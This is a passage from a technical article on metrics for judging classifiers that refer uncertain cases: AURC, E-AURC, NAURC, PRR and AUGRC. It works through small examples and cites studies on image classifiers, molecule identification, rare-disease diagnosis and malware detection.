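r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

They drew the curve for a network that got 29% of its test pictures wrong on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Its lowest possible AURC was 0.048. At an error rate of 30%, the formula gives 0.050. A model that is wrong on only 5% of cases but ranks them at random also has an expected AURC of 0.050. The two have the same area but very different curves:

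| Coverage | Selective risk: 30% errors, perfect ranking | Selective risk: 5% errors, random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 5% |
| 90% | 22.2% | 5% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 70% | 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 0% | 5% |

A clinic that can refer a fifth of its scans should choose the model with the random ranking, because 5% of the kept diagnoses would be wrong, compared with 12.5% for the other model. A clinic that can refer 30% should choose the other model, because none of its kept diagnoses would be wrong. The curves cross at a coverage of about 74%. Cattelan and Silva (2023) warn in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that AURC cannot show such a crossing.

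An AURC of 0.050 therefore gives little information about an uncertainty score unless the error rate is reported with it. Dividing AURC by the error rate gives a value that still depends on the error rate. With perfect rankings, it would be about 0.17 for a model with 30% errors and 0.03 for one with 5%, because even a perfect ranking starts to include errors at lower coverage when there are more of them. E-AURC and NAURC instead use the perfect-ranking area as a reference, although E-AURC still depends on the error rate, according to the malware study.

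### Judging the system or the score

Whether this mixture is a defect depends on what someone is choosing. A clinic buying a complete system wants few wrong diagnoses among the cases it does not refer to a doctor. It makes no difference to the patients whether the network avoided a mistake or the uncertainty score sent the scan to a doctor. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue for joint evaluation for this reason in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They treat preventing failures and detecting them as two parts of the same goal, and use AURC as their main measure. One of their examples compares Monte Carlo dropout with ConfidNet, an additional network trained to estimate the probability that a classifier gives to the true class. One method has the better accuracy and the other has the better failure AUROC, so they use AURC to decide between them.

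Another reason to evaluate the two together is that many methods for producing an uncertainty score also change the predictions, which makes failure AUROC hard to compare. Suppose retraining corrects model A's mistakes at ranks 8 and 10 and changes nothing else. The new model is plainly better, and its AURC falls from 0.153 to 0.110. But its failure AUROC drops from 0.76 to 0.33, because retraining removed the easily detected mistakes and left the confident one.

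*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) concludes that comparing failure AUROC is fair only when the underlying prediction models are the same. It adds that reporting accuracy as well does not solve the problem, because readers still cannot tell which model would do best with referral. Model A's two versions are easy to compare because the retrained one is at least as accurate as the original at every coverage. If one model were less accurate but ranked its mistakes better, accuracy and failure AUROC alone would not be enough to choose between them.

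AURC also depends on a classifier's accuracy, which is a problem for someone who wants to study uncertainty scores alone. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compares 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracies vary so much that AURC could largely reflect those differences, so the paper uses failure AUROC to reduce their effect. It also reports the largest coverage at which each classifier reaches a required accuracy, which is closer to what a clinic would want to know.

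A separate measure of the ranking is useful even to a buyer, because a bad ranking may be easy to repair. Cattelan and Silva examined 84 ImageNet classifiers. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach a 2% error rate because its selective risk never fell below 5% at any coverage. A classifier with a better ranking reached 2% while keeping 36.2% of its predictions. They then computed a new confidence score from EfficientNet-V2-XL's existing outputs, without retraining it, and the network reached 2% while keeping 55.3%. After similar repairs to the other classifiers, accuracy almost entirely determined how well each one performed with rejection.

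This result weakens the case for rejecting an accurate classifier because of a poor AURC. A buyer who looked only at the AURC of the original EfficientNet-V2-XL might have discarded a good network over an easily fixed fault. Failure AUROC would have indicated that the problem was the confidence score. It makes more sense to compare whole systems after repairing their scores, using risk at the intended coverage, or AURC if the coverage is unknown.

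Accuracy and ranking are also linked in training. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) divide the gap between a model's curve and the perfect-ranking curve into several sources, including label noise, the limits of the model and ranking errors. They note that one change can reduce more than one source. If the confidence score is the highest class probability, a network that estimates the true probabilities better tends to make fewer mistakes and also rank its predictions better. A lower AURC after such a change does not show how much of the gain came from accuracy and how much from ranking.

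Researchers can separate the effects by holding the predictions fixed. If two scores rank the same set of predictions, any difference in AURC comes from the ranking. For example, if an ensemble has a lower AURC than a single network, researchers can sort the ensemble's diagnoses by the single network's uncertainty score. The change in AURC from the single network to this hybrid comes from the different diagnoses, since the scans stay in the same order, and the remaining change from the hybrid to the full ensemble comes from the ranking. Cattelan and Silva cite several studies suggesting that ensembles help mainly because they predict better, in which case most of the improvement would come in the first step.

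## What do random and perfect-ranking baselines correct?

An AURC of 0.153 may be good or bad, depending on how many mistakes the model makes. It can be compared with the area the same predictions would have if the clinic referred cases in random order, and with the area if it referred every misdiagnosed case before any correctly diagnosed one. Both reference values depend only on the error rate r, so anyone who knows a model's accuracy can compute them.

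### Deriving the two areas

Under random referral, the expected selective risk is r at every coverage, so the random baseline is a horizontal line at height r and the area under it is r.

Under a perfect ranking, the selective risk is zero up to a coverage of 1 − r, and every case kept beyond that is a mistake. At a higher coverage c, the mistakes amount to c − (1 − r) of all cases. Dividing by c gives

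selective risk under perfect ranking = 1 − (1 − r)/c

Integrating this from c = 1 − r to c = 1 gives the formula already used for the lowest possible AURC:

r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

Geifman and colleagues use this integral to approximate an exact sum over the test cases. The two hardly differ on their 10,000 CIFAR-100 pictures, at 0.04800 and 0.04802. The difference matters on ten scans, where model A's perfect-ranking area is 0.065 by the exact sum and 0.050 by the integral, so the ten-scan figures below use exact sums.

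With the highest class probability as the confidence score, the CIFAR-100 network's selective risk was about 0.29 at full coverage and 0.06 at half coverage. Random referral would have left the risk at 0.29, and a perfect ranking would have brought it to zero at any coverage below 0.71. At half coverage, the score therefore achieved about four fifths of the reduction that a perfect ranking would have.

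### Subtracting the perfect-ranking area

Geifman and colleagues wanted a measure that would allow comparisons across problems, so they subtracted the part of the area that no ranking can avoid:

E-AURC = AURC − perfect-ranking area

Subtracting gives 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088 for model A and 0.085 − 0.010 = 0.075 for model B. Model B still has the better value even though its failure AUROC is worse than chance and A's is 0.76, so the subtraction has not removed the effect of accuracy.

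The reason is that the perfect-ranking area is small when errors are rare. It is roughly r²/2, so halving the error rate divides it by four but only halves the random area. A model that ranks at random has an expected E-AURC of

−(1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

which is 0.25 at an error rate of 30% and 0.09 at 10%. A useless score therefore gets a much better E-AURC when it comes with an accurate model.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* demonstrates this with two imaginary classifiers that give every case the same confidence. One is wrong on 80% of cases and the other on 20%. Neither can rank its cases, but their E-AURCs are 0.318 and 0.178. The paper concludes that E-AURC favours accurate models, which is true up to an error rate of 63%, where the expression above peaks and begins to fall. A classifier that was wrong 95% of the time and ranked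 at random would have an E-AURC of about 0.15, better than the classifier with 20% errors.

E-AURC does work for perfect rankings, which get zero at any accuracy. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, one stock-picking program is right 95% of the time and always equally confident. Another is right only 40% of the time but is always more confident in its correct predictions than in its wrong ones. An investor who can skip most stocks should use the second program and act only on its confident predictions. AURC is nevertheless better for the first program, at 0.05, than for the second, at 0.233 by the formula above (the paper has 0.12). E-AURC is better for the second, at zero compared with 0.05. But a perfect ranking doesn't always make a better system, because an investor who has to act on more than about 42% of the stocks would make fewer mistakes with the first program.

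Among the 523 real ImageNet classifiers, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with ranking, as measured by failure AUROC (rank correlation 0.03). Within families of similar networks, the correlation was often strong, but its sign varied. It was 0.84 for 31 vision transformers and −0.70 for 15 EfficientNetV2 networks. Failure AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, improved it more than the other training methods in the comparison, while Monte Carlo dropout lowered it in all eleven networks tested.

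EfficientNet-V2-XL, for example, had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller vision transformer. But its selective risk never fell below 5%, while that of ViT-B/32-SAM stayed below 5% at every coverage under 50%.

### Placing a score between the baselines

Cattelan and Silva fix the scale at both ends by dividing E-AURC by the distance between the baselines:

NAURC = (AURC − perfect-ranking area) / (r − perfect-ranking area)

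A perfect ranking gets 0, and a random one gets 1 on average. Model A's NAURC is 0.088/0.235 = 0.38, and model B's is 0.075/0.090 = 0.83. This reverses the order of the two models.

The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, runs the other way, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one:

PRR = (random area − the score's area) / (random area − perfect-ranking area)

PRR depends on which curve the areas come from. On a risk-coverage curve, PRR is one minus NAURC, which gives 0.62 for A and 0.17 for B. On an error-retention curve, where a perfect expert answers the referred cases, it is 0.52 for A and −0.11 for B. Reports of PRR should therefore state which curve was used, since model B looks slightly better than random on the first and slightly worse on the second.

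When each prediction is either right or wrong and there are no ties, the error-retention version of PRR equals 2 × failure AUROC − 1. This is because swapping a mistake with the correct prediction just below it in the ranking lowers the area by the same amount anywhere on the list and puts exactly one more pair in the right order. PRR therefore adds no information beyond failure AUROC in this case. It is more useful when errors are a matter of degree, as in translation quality.

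The table adds models C and D from the AURC comparison, and a retrained version of model A that no longer makes the mistakes at ranks 8 and 10.

| Model | Wrong at ranks | Random area | Perfect-ranking area | AURC | E-AURC | NAURC | PRR (error-retention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 8, 10 | 0.30 | 0.065 | 0.153 | 0.088 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| B | 5 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.83 | −0.11 |
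| C | 1, 10 | 0.20 | 0.031 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 1.61 | 0.00 |
| D | 5, 6 | 0.20 | 0.031 | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| A, retrained | 4 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 1.11 | −0.33 |

Traub and colleagues object that NAURC is a linear rescaling of AURC and so keeps its faults. Models C and D, for example, have the same accuracy and failure AUROC, but C's NAURC is more than twice D's. For a single set of predictions, NAURC and AURC always rank competing scores in the same order. Cattelan and Silva regard this as an advantage, because tuning a score to improve NAURC also improves AURC. It is an advantage only if AURC's heavy weight on confident mistakes is appropriate.

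The retrained model is better than the original, but its E-AURC rises from 0.088 to 0.100 and its NAURC from 0.38 to 1.11, where higher values are worse. Like failure AUROC, NAURC measures only the ranking, so it is a bad way to choose between complete systems.

A NAURC above 1 means the ranking did worse than the random average. This can happen when a score systematically assigns lower uncertainty to mistakes, although Band and colleagues describe random uncertainty estimates as the worst possible. On a large test set with 10% errors, a score that ranked every mistake as more certain than every correct prediction would have a NAURC of about 3.4. The scale has no fixed upper limit, because the worst possible value grows as errors become rarer.

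A NAURC just below 1 is also weak evidence of skill on a small test set. If we shuffled model B's ten scans, its single mistake would land at rank 5 or later 60% of the time, so most random orders would score as well as B's order (0.83) or better. The average random score is higher than the typical one because a mistake at rank 1 or 2 adds so much to the area.

### NAURC on real classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tried to repair the confidence scores of their 84 ImageNet classifiers. They compared more than 20 ways of computing confidence from the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities, and measured the results with NAURC. One of the best methods subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides by a measure of the logits' overall size, and takes the largest result as the confidence. They tuned the size measure's one adjustable setting on 5,000 labelled pictures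 and tested on 45,000 others, repeating this with ten random splits.

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the new score cut NAURC from 0.44 to 0.17. For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, using the highest class probability as the score already gave an NAURC of 0.18, and no method improved on it noticeably. 58 of the 84 classifiers improved considerably. The adjustment came close to its best result with fewer than 500 labelled images.

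After the repairs, the classifiers' NAURCs were much more alike, but the more accurate classifiers still tended to have lower values. Cattelan and Silva interpret this to mean that better classifiers are also better at predicting their own failures. Some of the pattern could come from the measure itself, because fixing both ends of the scale doesn't guarantee that a value between them means the same thing at every error rate.

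For example, suppose uncertainty scores s run from 0 to 1, with density 2s for wrong predictions and 2(1 − s) for right ones, so wrong predictions tend to have higher scores. Failure AUROC is then 5/6 at any error rate, but NAURC is 0.23 if 10% of predictions are wrong and 0.28 if half are. This difference is much smaller than the improvement for EfficientNet-V2-XL, but it is large enough to matter when two classifiers have similar NAURCs and very different accuracies.

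They also tested the repaired scores on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected with the original ImageNet procedure. NAURC got worse for every classifier, but its values on the old and new test sets had a correlation of 0.98, and the loss of accuracy could explain the decline. ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 80.8% accuracy to 69.8%. It could get back to 80.8% by keeping 76.2% of its predictions when they were ranked by highest class probability, or 78.7% when they were ranked by the repaired score.

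*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly why a normalized area is useful. It studied programs that identify molecules from mass spectra, the patterns produced when an instrument breaks molecules into charged fragments. Each program ranks up to 256 candidate molecules per spectrum. An ensemble of five networks ranked the right molecule first for only 13.1% of the 17,556 test spectra, and in its top 20 for 47.6%.

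With so many errors, a raw AURC is hard to interpret. On the strict task, where only the first candidate counts, even a perfect ranking has an area of about 0.60, compared with 0.87 for a random one. On the lenient task, where any of the top 20 counts, the areas are about 0.17 and 0.52. Jürgens and colleagues therefore used the NAURC formula, under the name "relative AURC". The entropy of the averaged candidate probabilities scored 0.35 on the strict task and 0.36 on the lenient one. The corresponding AURCs would be about 0.69 and 0.30, which could easily make the entropy look far better on the lenient task.

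Some scores were nearly useless on this scale. Uncertainty about the molecule's individual structural features had a relative AURC of 0.9 or higher, close to random. But beating random referral can be too easy. Counting the candidates for each spectrum, and trusting the program more when there were fewer, scored 0.39 on the lenient task, almost as good as the entropy of five networks. A simple rule like this is a more demanding baseline than random order, and it shows how much of a score's success comes from recognizing that some cases are easy.

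### When a perfect ranking is impossible

The perfect-ranking curve sorts the test cases by whether each prediction turned out to be right, which cannot be known in advance if the outcome is partly random. Suppose every scan has the same 20% chance of a wrong diagnosis because of noise, and nothing in the image indicates which diagnoses will be wrong. Any score then has an expected selective risk of 20% at every coverage and an expected AURC of 0.20. The perfect-ranking area for the same error rate is 0.02, so even the best possible score would have an expected E-AURC of 0.18 and a NAURC of 1, the same as a random score.

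More often, some cases are noisier than others. Suppose half the scans are always diagnosed correctly and the other half have a 40% chance of error. The overall error rate is still 20%. The best achievable ranking retains the always-correct half first, which gives an area of 0.061 and a NAURC of 0.22. A developer who saw 0.22 might spend months looking for a better score when none exists for these predictions.

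Rabanser and Papernot try to separate such causes. They define the gap at each coverage as the accuracy under perfect ranking minus the model's actual accuracy on kept cases. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives E-AURC. They then propose an upper bound on the gap, made up of five terms:

- noise that makes the true class unpredictable from the input
- the limits of the model, which may be too simple to learn the best rule
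- ranking errors, where the score does not follow the true chance of being right
- sampling error from a finite test set
- imperfect training and distribution shift

The list is a useful guide to possible causes, but the bound does not hold as printed. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, the scans contain no information about who has it, and a program diagnoses everyone as diseased. At 10% coverage, the perfect-ranking accuracy is 100% and the program's expected accuracy is 20%, so the gap is 0.8. By the paper's definitions, the noise term is 0.2. The ranking term is zero because all cases are equally likely to be wrong. The model term is the difference between the program's chance of being right and the chance of disease, and it is also zero because both are 20%. With a large test set and no shift, the terms add up to only 0.2. The model term does not account for the program always picking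 the less likely class.

A simpler division from their proof does hold:

gap = (perfect ranking − best achievable ranking) + (best achievable ranking − actual ranking)

Here each ranking stands for its accuracy at the same coverage, and the best achievable ranking sorts cases by their true chance of being right. A better score can reduce only the second part. In the example with a safe half and a noisy half, a score with an AURC of 0.10 would have an E-AURC of 0.079. About half, 0.040, comes from noise that no score could remove, and the rest from imperfect ranking.

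In practice, nobody knows the true chance of error for each case. Repeated labels can help because disagreement between experts shows which cases are ambiguous. Rabanser and Papernot used CIFAR images with extra human labels and found that accuracy-coverage curves were lower for images on which people disagreed more. The gaps were also larger for simple networks than for powerful ones. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number to improve calibration, left the gap almost unchanged, while ensembles reduced it most.

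These experiments provide evidence that noise and model limits are causes, but they do not measure how much each contributes. Noisier images and weaker networks both produce more errors, and E-AURC usually rises with the error rate even if the ranking is no worse. Ensembles change the predictions as well as the scores, so their smaller gaps may not come from better ranking.

### Leaving a baseline off the plot

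Without the random baseline, a reader can't tell how much of a result comes from the uncertainty score. On an accuracy-rejection plot, the baseline is a horizontal line at the accuracy without referral, so a reader can draw it if the curve includes that point. If the plot starts at 50% referral, or a table gives only areas, the reader needs the error rate without referral. Leaving out the baseline is more misleading on an error-retention plot, because error falls steadily as more cases go to a perfect expert, even when they are chosen at random.

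Without the perfect-ranking curve, a reader can't tell whether a disappointing result is the score's fault. The formula for this curve also gives the minimum amount of referral needed. To bring the selective risk down to a target t, coverage can be at most

(1 − r)/(1 − t)

A model that gets 30% of cases wrong can keep at most 0.70/0.95, or 74%, of them if the error rate among the cases it keeps must be 5% or lower. It must refer the other 26%. If the doctors can read only 20% of the scans, no uncertainty score will meet the target, and the clinic needs a more accurate model or more doctors. Noise may raise the required referral rate further, so the perfect-ranking curve is best treated as a limit rather than a goal.

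Each model also needs its own pair of baselines, because they depend on its error rate. If a plot of models A and B showed only A's random baseline, at 70% accuracy, B's score would look good because B's accuracy never falls below 80%. But B's own random baseline is at 90%, and B's accuracy is below it at every referral rate from 10% to 50%.

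## Should errors be counted per kept case or per case received?

Selective risk divides the wrong diagnoses that remain after referral by the number of scans the model kept, while generalized risk divides them by the number of scans received. At 80% coverage, model A has a selective risk of 25% and a generalized risk of 20%, while model B has 12.5% and 10%.

At any single coverage, both measures rank models the same way, because generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. The choice of denominator starts to matter when risk is averaged over many coverages.

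### Averaging a risk whose denominator shrinks

Traub and colleagues argue that selective risk suits a patient who already knows the model kept the scan. For a patient who has just arrived, and whose scan might still go to a doctor, the relevant figure is generalized risk, the probability that the model keeps the scan and gets the diagnosis wrong. They therefore use generalized risk when averaging over all thresholds.

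Averaging selective risks is mathematically valid, but the way it weights mistakes is open to practical objection. When k cases are kept, each kept mistake adds 1/k to the selective risk, so a confident mistake counts most at low coverage. Each kept mistake always adds 1/n to the generalized risk, where n is the total number of cases.

AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. With 10,000 cases, AUGRC weights a mistake on the most certain case twice as heavily as one in the middle of the ranking, while AURC weights it about 14 times as heavily.

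### Five requirements for a summary measure

Traub and colleagues list five properties that a measure covering all thresholds should have:

- Task alignment: it responds to both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
- Monotonicity: it improves when one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- Ranking interpretability: it judges a ranking by the number of swaps needed to make it perfect, as failure AUROC does.
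- Score flexibility: it works with any confidence score, including one from a separate program.
- Error flexibility: it works with other losses besides right or wrong, such as one that allows for rare classes.

They find that AUGRC meets all five and that the existing measures do not:

| Measure | Requirements it fails, according to Traub and colleagues |
|---|---|
| AURC, area under the accuracy-rejection curve | monotonicity, ranking interpretability |
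| E-AURC | monotonicity, ranking interpretability, error flexibility |
| NAURC | monotonicity, ranking interpretability |
| Failure AUROC | task alignment, monotonicity, error flexibility |
| Brier score, log loss | monotonicity, score flexibility, error flexibility |
| Area under the F1-retention curve | monotonicity, error flexibility |

The Brier score and log loss penalize predicted probabilities that are far from the outcome, so they also depend on calibration, which does not affect the order in which cases are referred.

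The second requirement depends on the third, because AURC fails monotonicity only if swaps are the right measure of ranking quality. AURC does pass a more basic test: it always improves (falls) when a mistake is corrected or moved to a less certain position. AUGRC passes this test too, but failure AUROC does not. It worsened from 0.76 to 0.33 when retraining removed two of model A's three mistakes. The choice between AURC and AUGRC depends on how many uncertain mistakes are as bad as one confident mistake, and the five requirements are built on one answer to that question.

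AUGRC also shares a limitation with AURC. Lei and colleagues proved that two systems can have the same risk-coverage curve even though one makes more serious mistakes. Any area computed from that curve is then the same for both systems, including AUGRC when it uses plain errors. Replacing the plain error with a measure of each mistake's severity solves the problem, but the simple formula that follows then no longer applies.

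### AUGRC from two randomly drawn patients

For plain errors, AUGRC depends only on accuracy (acc) and failure AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

To see why, draw one patient at random, then draw a second and use that patient's uncertainty score as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the first patient's diagnosis is wrong and that the model keeps it. There are two ways this can happen:

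1. The first diagnosis is wrong and the second is right, which has probability acc × (1 − acc). The model keeps the wrong one if it ranks it as the more certain of the two, which has probability 1 − failure AUROC.
2. Both diagnoses are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)². Either is equally likely to be the more certain, so the model keeps the first half of the time.

AUGRC is half the probability that the more confident of two randomly drawn diagnoses is wrong. For model A, that probability is 19% and AUGRC is 0.095. Traub and colleagues leave out the half when they describe AUGRC as the probability that both cases are wrong, or that one is wrong and has the higher confidence.

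The formula gives the following values for the ten-scan models. A perfect ranking leaves only the second term, and a random ranking has an expected AUGRC of half the error rate.

| Model | Wrong at ranks | First term (ranking) | Second term (perfect ranking) | AUGRC | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 8, 10 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.150 |
| B | 5 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
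| C | 1, 10 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| D | 5, 6 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| E | 4, 5, 6 | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.165 | 0.150 |
| A, retrained | 4 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.065 | 0.050 |

Models C and D have the same accuracy and failure AUROC, so they have the same AUGRC, although C's AURC is twice D's. Model E has lower accuracy and a lower failure AUROC than C, and its AUGRC is worse than C's even though its AURC is better. Retraining model A improves its AUGRC from 0.095 to 0.065.

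The first term is the excess over a perfect ranking. It is 0.05 for both A and B because each ranking is five swaps away from perfect, and with ten scans each swap adds 1/10², or 0.01. A's ranking is still better than B's, because A has more pairs of right and wrong diagnoses that could be in the wrong order. Dividing the excess by acc × (1 − acc) corrects for this difference. It gives 0.05/0.21 = 0.24 for A and 0.05/0.09 = 0.56 for B, which are one minus their failure AUROCs.

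On a small test set, the value depends on how the program computes the area. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) joins the points of the generalized-risk curve with straight lines, which gives the values in the table. Averaging the generalized risks at 1, 2, … n kept cases, as AURC does with selective risks, increases each value by the error rate divided by 2n. Model A would then have 0.110 and model B 0.060. The difference is negligible with thousands of cases, but it can still reverse a very close comparison.

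Straight lines also handle tied scores correctly on a generalized-risk curve. They match the average over all orders of the tied cases, because each extra case from a tied group adds the same expected number of mistakes and the denominator stays the same. On an accuracy-rejection curve, straight lines across ties overstate performance.

### The same area under an older name

For plain errors, AUGRC equals R-AUC, the area under the error-retention curve, because both divide the number of kept mistakes by the number of all cases. The "error over all ten" columns in the first table for models A and B therefore show their generalized risks. The area under the curve is 0.095 for A and 0.055 for B.

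Traub and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves correspond. They added the argument for preferring this area to AURC and the formula linking it to failure AUROC. The two names also suggest different readings, with R-AUC describing a team in which a perfect expert answers the referred cases and AUGRC describing how often the model's mistakes go unnoticed, whatever happens to the referred cases.

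Malinin and colleagues chose R-AUC because it improves with either better predictions or better uncertainty estimates, which is the first of the five requirements. R-AUC can also be used when errors vary in size, as in temperature forecasting, where failure AUROC is undefined because forecasts aren't simply right or wrong.

### When AURC and failure AUROC disagree

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* shows that failure AUROC can mislead when accuracy changes. The experiment took a network with 95.3% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set and counted its 300 least certain correct predictions as wrong, which lowered accuracy to 92.3%. The altered network cannot be better than the original at any threshold, yet its failure AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981 because the new mistakes were all easy to detect. AURC, for which lower is better, correctly rose from 0.0044 to 0.0061. AUGRC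 must also rise, because every additional mistake has a positive weight.

If two models have the same accuracy, AURC and failure AUROC can disagree about which is better only when the models' curves cross. The same paper proves that, at equal accuracy, one model's risk-coverage curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere exactly when its ROC curve for detecting mistakes is too. In that case both areas favour the same model.

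The curves for models C and D cross. Model D has no mistakes among its four most certain diagnoses, while model C's most certain diagnosis is wrong. At 50% coverage each has one mistake. From 60% to 90% coverage, model C still has one and model D has two. D is therefore better for a clinic that keeps at most four scans in ten, and C is better for one that keeps six to nine. D has a much better AURC because AURC gives so much weight to low coverages. The models tie on failure AUROC and AUGRC, so those metrics don't show that each model is better for some clinics.

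### Does the measure change which method wins?

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets: house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, wildlife photographs, a regrouped part of ImageNet called BREEDS, and tissue slides from lymph nodes. The scores included the highest class probability, several based on Monte Carlo dropout, and scores from networks trained to abstain. To check that the results did not depend on a few test pictures, they drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set, each the same size as the original set and drawn at random with replacement. They ranked the 13 scores on each sample and averaged the ranks.

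Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. Statistical tests on the samples suggested that both sets of rankings were stable, so Traub and colleagues attribute the changes to the measures themselves.

That figure probably overstates the effect of the measures alone, because for some methods they chose training settings separately for each measure, so AURC and AUGRC were not always ranking the same networks. Their appendix also ranks the scores on the original test sets with the same settings for both measures. There, the same three scores lead under both measures on four of the six datasets. On BREEDS, for example, the entropy score from DeepGamblers ranked seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC with separate settings, but first by AURC and second by AUGRC with shared settings.

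Some large differences in ranking remain even with shared settings. On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers abstention score ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while the entropy of averaged dropout predictions ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC. As described earlier, DeepGamblers had better accuracy and failure AUROC than the dropout method but a worse AURC. Its AUGRC is better, at 0.0044 compared with 0.0047.

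A few confident mistakes caused the reversal, and many of them were on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", a network's confident answer of "cat" is counted as a confident mistake. The four mistakes behind the early peaks in the DeepGamblers risk curve add less than 0.0004 to its AUGRC, under a tenth of the total. Wrong labels can still affect AUGRC, but a handful of them can no longer dominate it.

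Whether this is an advantage depends on how many of the confident mistakes are real, and you can't tell that from the area alone. If they are mostly bad labels, a measure should not give them so much weight, but real ones are the mistakes that referral is least likely to catch.

### Two scores for the same predictions

When two uncertainty scores rank the same set of predictions, accuracy is the same for both, so only failure AUROC can differ in the AUGRC formula. AUGRC and failure AUROC therefore always agree on which score is better, and reporting both adds no further evidence.

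Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, make this point in a study of rare diseases. Their main program compares a patient's symptoms with 8,553 disease profiles and ranks the diseases by how well they match. To decide when to trust the first disease on the list, a clinician could use its match score as a measure of confidence, or use the margin between the first and second diseases' scores. The margin should work better if some patients get high match scores for every disease, for example because their records list more symptoms. Subtracting one score from the other removes the increase common to both.

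For 4,780 patients with extremely rare diseases, the program ranked the right disease first in 25.4% of cases. It was right for 45.8% of the tenth of patients with the highest match scores, and for 81.0% of the tenth with the largest margins. The margin also had a better AUGRC than the match score, at 0.317 compared with 0.343. Jiang and colleagues do not count the AUGRC difference as independent support, because it follows from the failure AUROCs. When they checked the formula on their own results, it matched the measured areas to within 0.00001.

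The accuracy figures are uncertain because the patient records and disease profiles share sources. A stricter correction for this overlap lowers the program's accuracy to 5.2%. The argument about AUGRC does not depend on which figure is right.

Exomiser, a baseline tool that clinicians already use, ranked the right gene first for 13.3% of such patients when given only their symptoms. Its top score had an AUGRC of 0.447, slightly worse than the 0.434 expected from a random ranking, while the margin had an AUGRC of 0.407.

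For the same set of predictions, one confidence score can be better over the whole curve while another is better at a single operating point. In another test, a keyword-matching program linked 12,741 mentions of diseases in medical texts to dictionary entries. Ranking the links by margin gave a better AUGRC than ranking them by raw match score (0.102 versus 0.113, where lower is better). But among the most confident tenth of links, accuracy was 8.2 percentage points higher with the raw match score, though that difference could be due to chance.

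A comparison of this kind also needs many labelled cases. When two classifiers predict the same class for a case, its true label can affect which has the lower AUGRC, though not which is more accurate, because a wrong prediction raises AUGRC more for the classifier that ranked the case higher in confidence. Kuboyama calculated how many labels are enough to determine the winner, whatever the remaining labels are. In ten tests with pretrained image classifiers and 10,000 pictures each, finding the best confidence score required 68–91% of the labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best AUGRC still required 50–67%.

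### Users who keep only the surest cases

Some researchers want the extra weight on confident mistakes. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* considered AUGRC for comparing programs that detect malicious Android apps, but chose E-AURC as its main summary of the ranking. The paper focuses on malware that a program confidently labels harmless, since no analyst will look at it. It also notes that two scores can have the same failure AUROC but different numbers of confident mistakes, as models C and D do.

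This reasoning suits a user who will act on only the small share of predictions ranked most certain. At 10% coverage, a few mistakes near the top of the ranking make up a large part of what the user relies on. The reasoning is less convincing for the paper's simulated deployment, which aims to refer about 12% of apps to analysts. The program keeps the other 88%, and among those a mistake at the top of the ranking does as much harm as one in the middle.

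The choice made little difference in that study, where AUGRC and E-AURC ranked the methods in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.91).

### Accuracy still counts

AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking using a weighting set by its formula rather than by the user. For a model with 90% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.90, raising accuracy by one percentage point lowers AUGRC about twice as much as raising failure AUROC by 0.01. Ranking has less effect on AUGRC when mistakes are rarer.

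The ranking also has little effect on AUGRC when a model is almost always wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested eight small language models on the rarest diseases, and the best was right for 4.6% of patients. Its AUGRC would be 0.455 with a perfect ranking and 0.477 with a random one. The symptom-matching program, at 25.4% accuracy, would have an AUGRC of 0.373 even with a random ranking. AUGRC therefore puts the two systems in the right order for someone choosing between them, but it gives almost no information about how good the language model's uncertainty score is. Failure AUROC would measure that.

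AUGRC also can't show where two curves cross. The model with 30% errors and a perfect ranking had the same AURC as the model with 5% errors and a random ranking, but their AUGRCs are 0.045 and 0.025. The second model looks clearly better by AUGRC, although a clinic that can refer 30% of its scans should still choose the first.

Traub and colleagues suggest using only part of the area under the curve if some coverages are irrelevant to an application. Models C and D tie over the full range, but a clinic that can refer at most a fifth of its scans only needs to compare them between 80% and 100% coverage. There, the average generalized risk is 0.125 for C and 0.200 for D. Selective risk would also favour C in this range, because the number of kept cases it divides by changes by only a fifth, so a confident mistake gains little extra weight.

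## What do retention curves show when the data shift?

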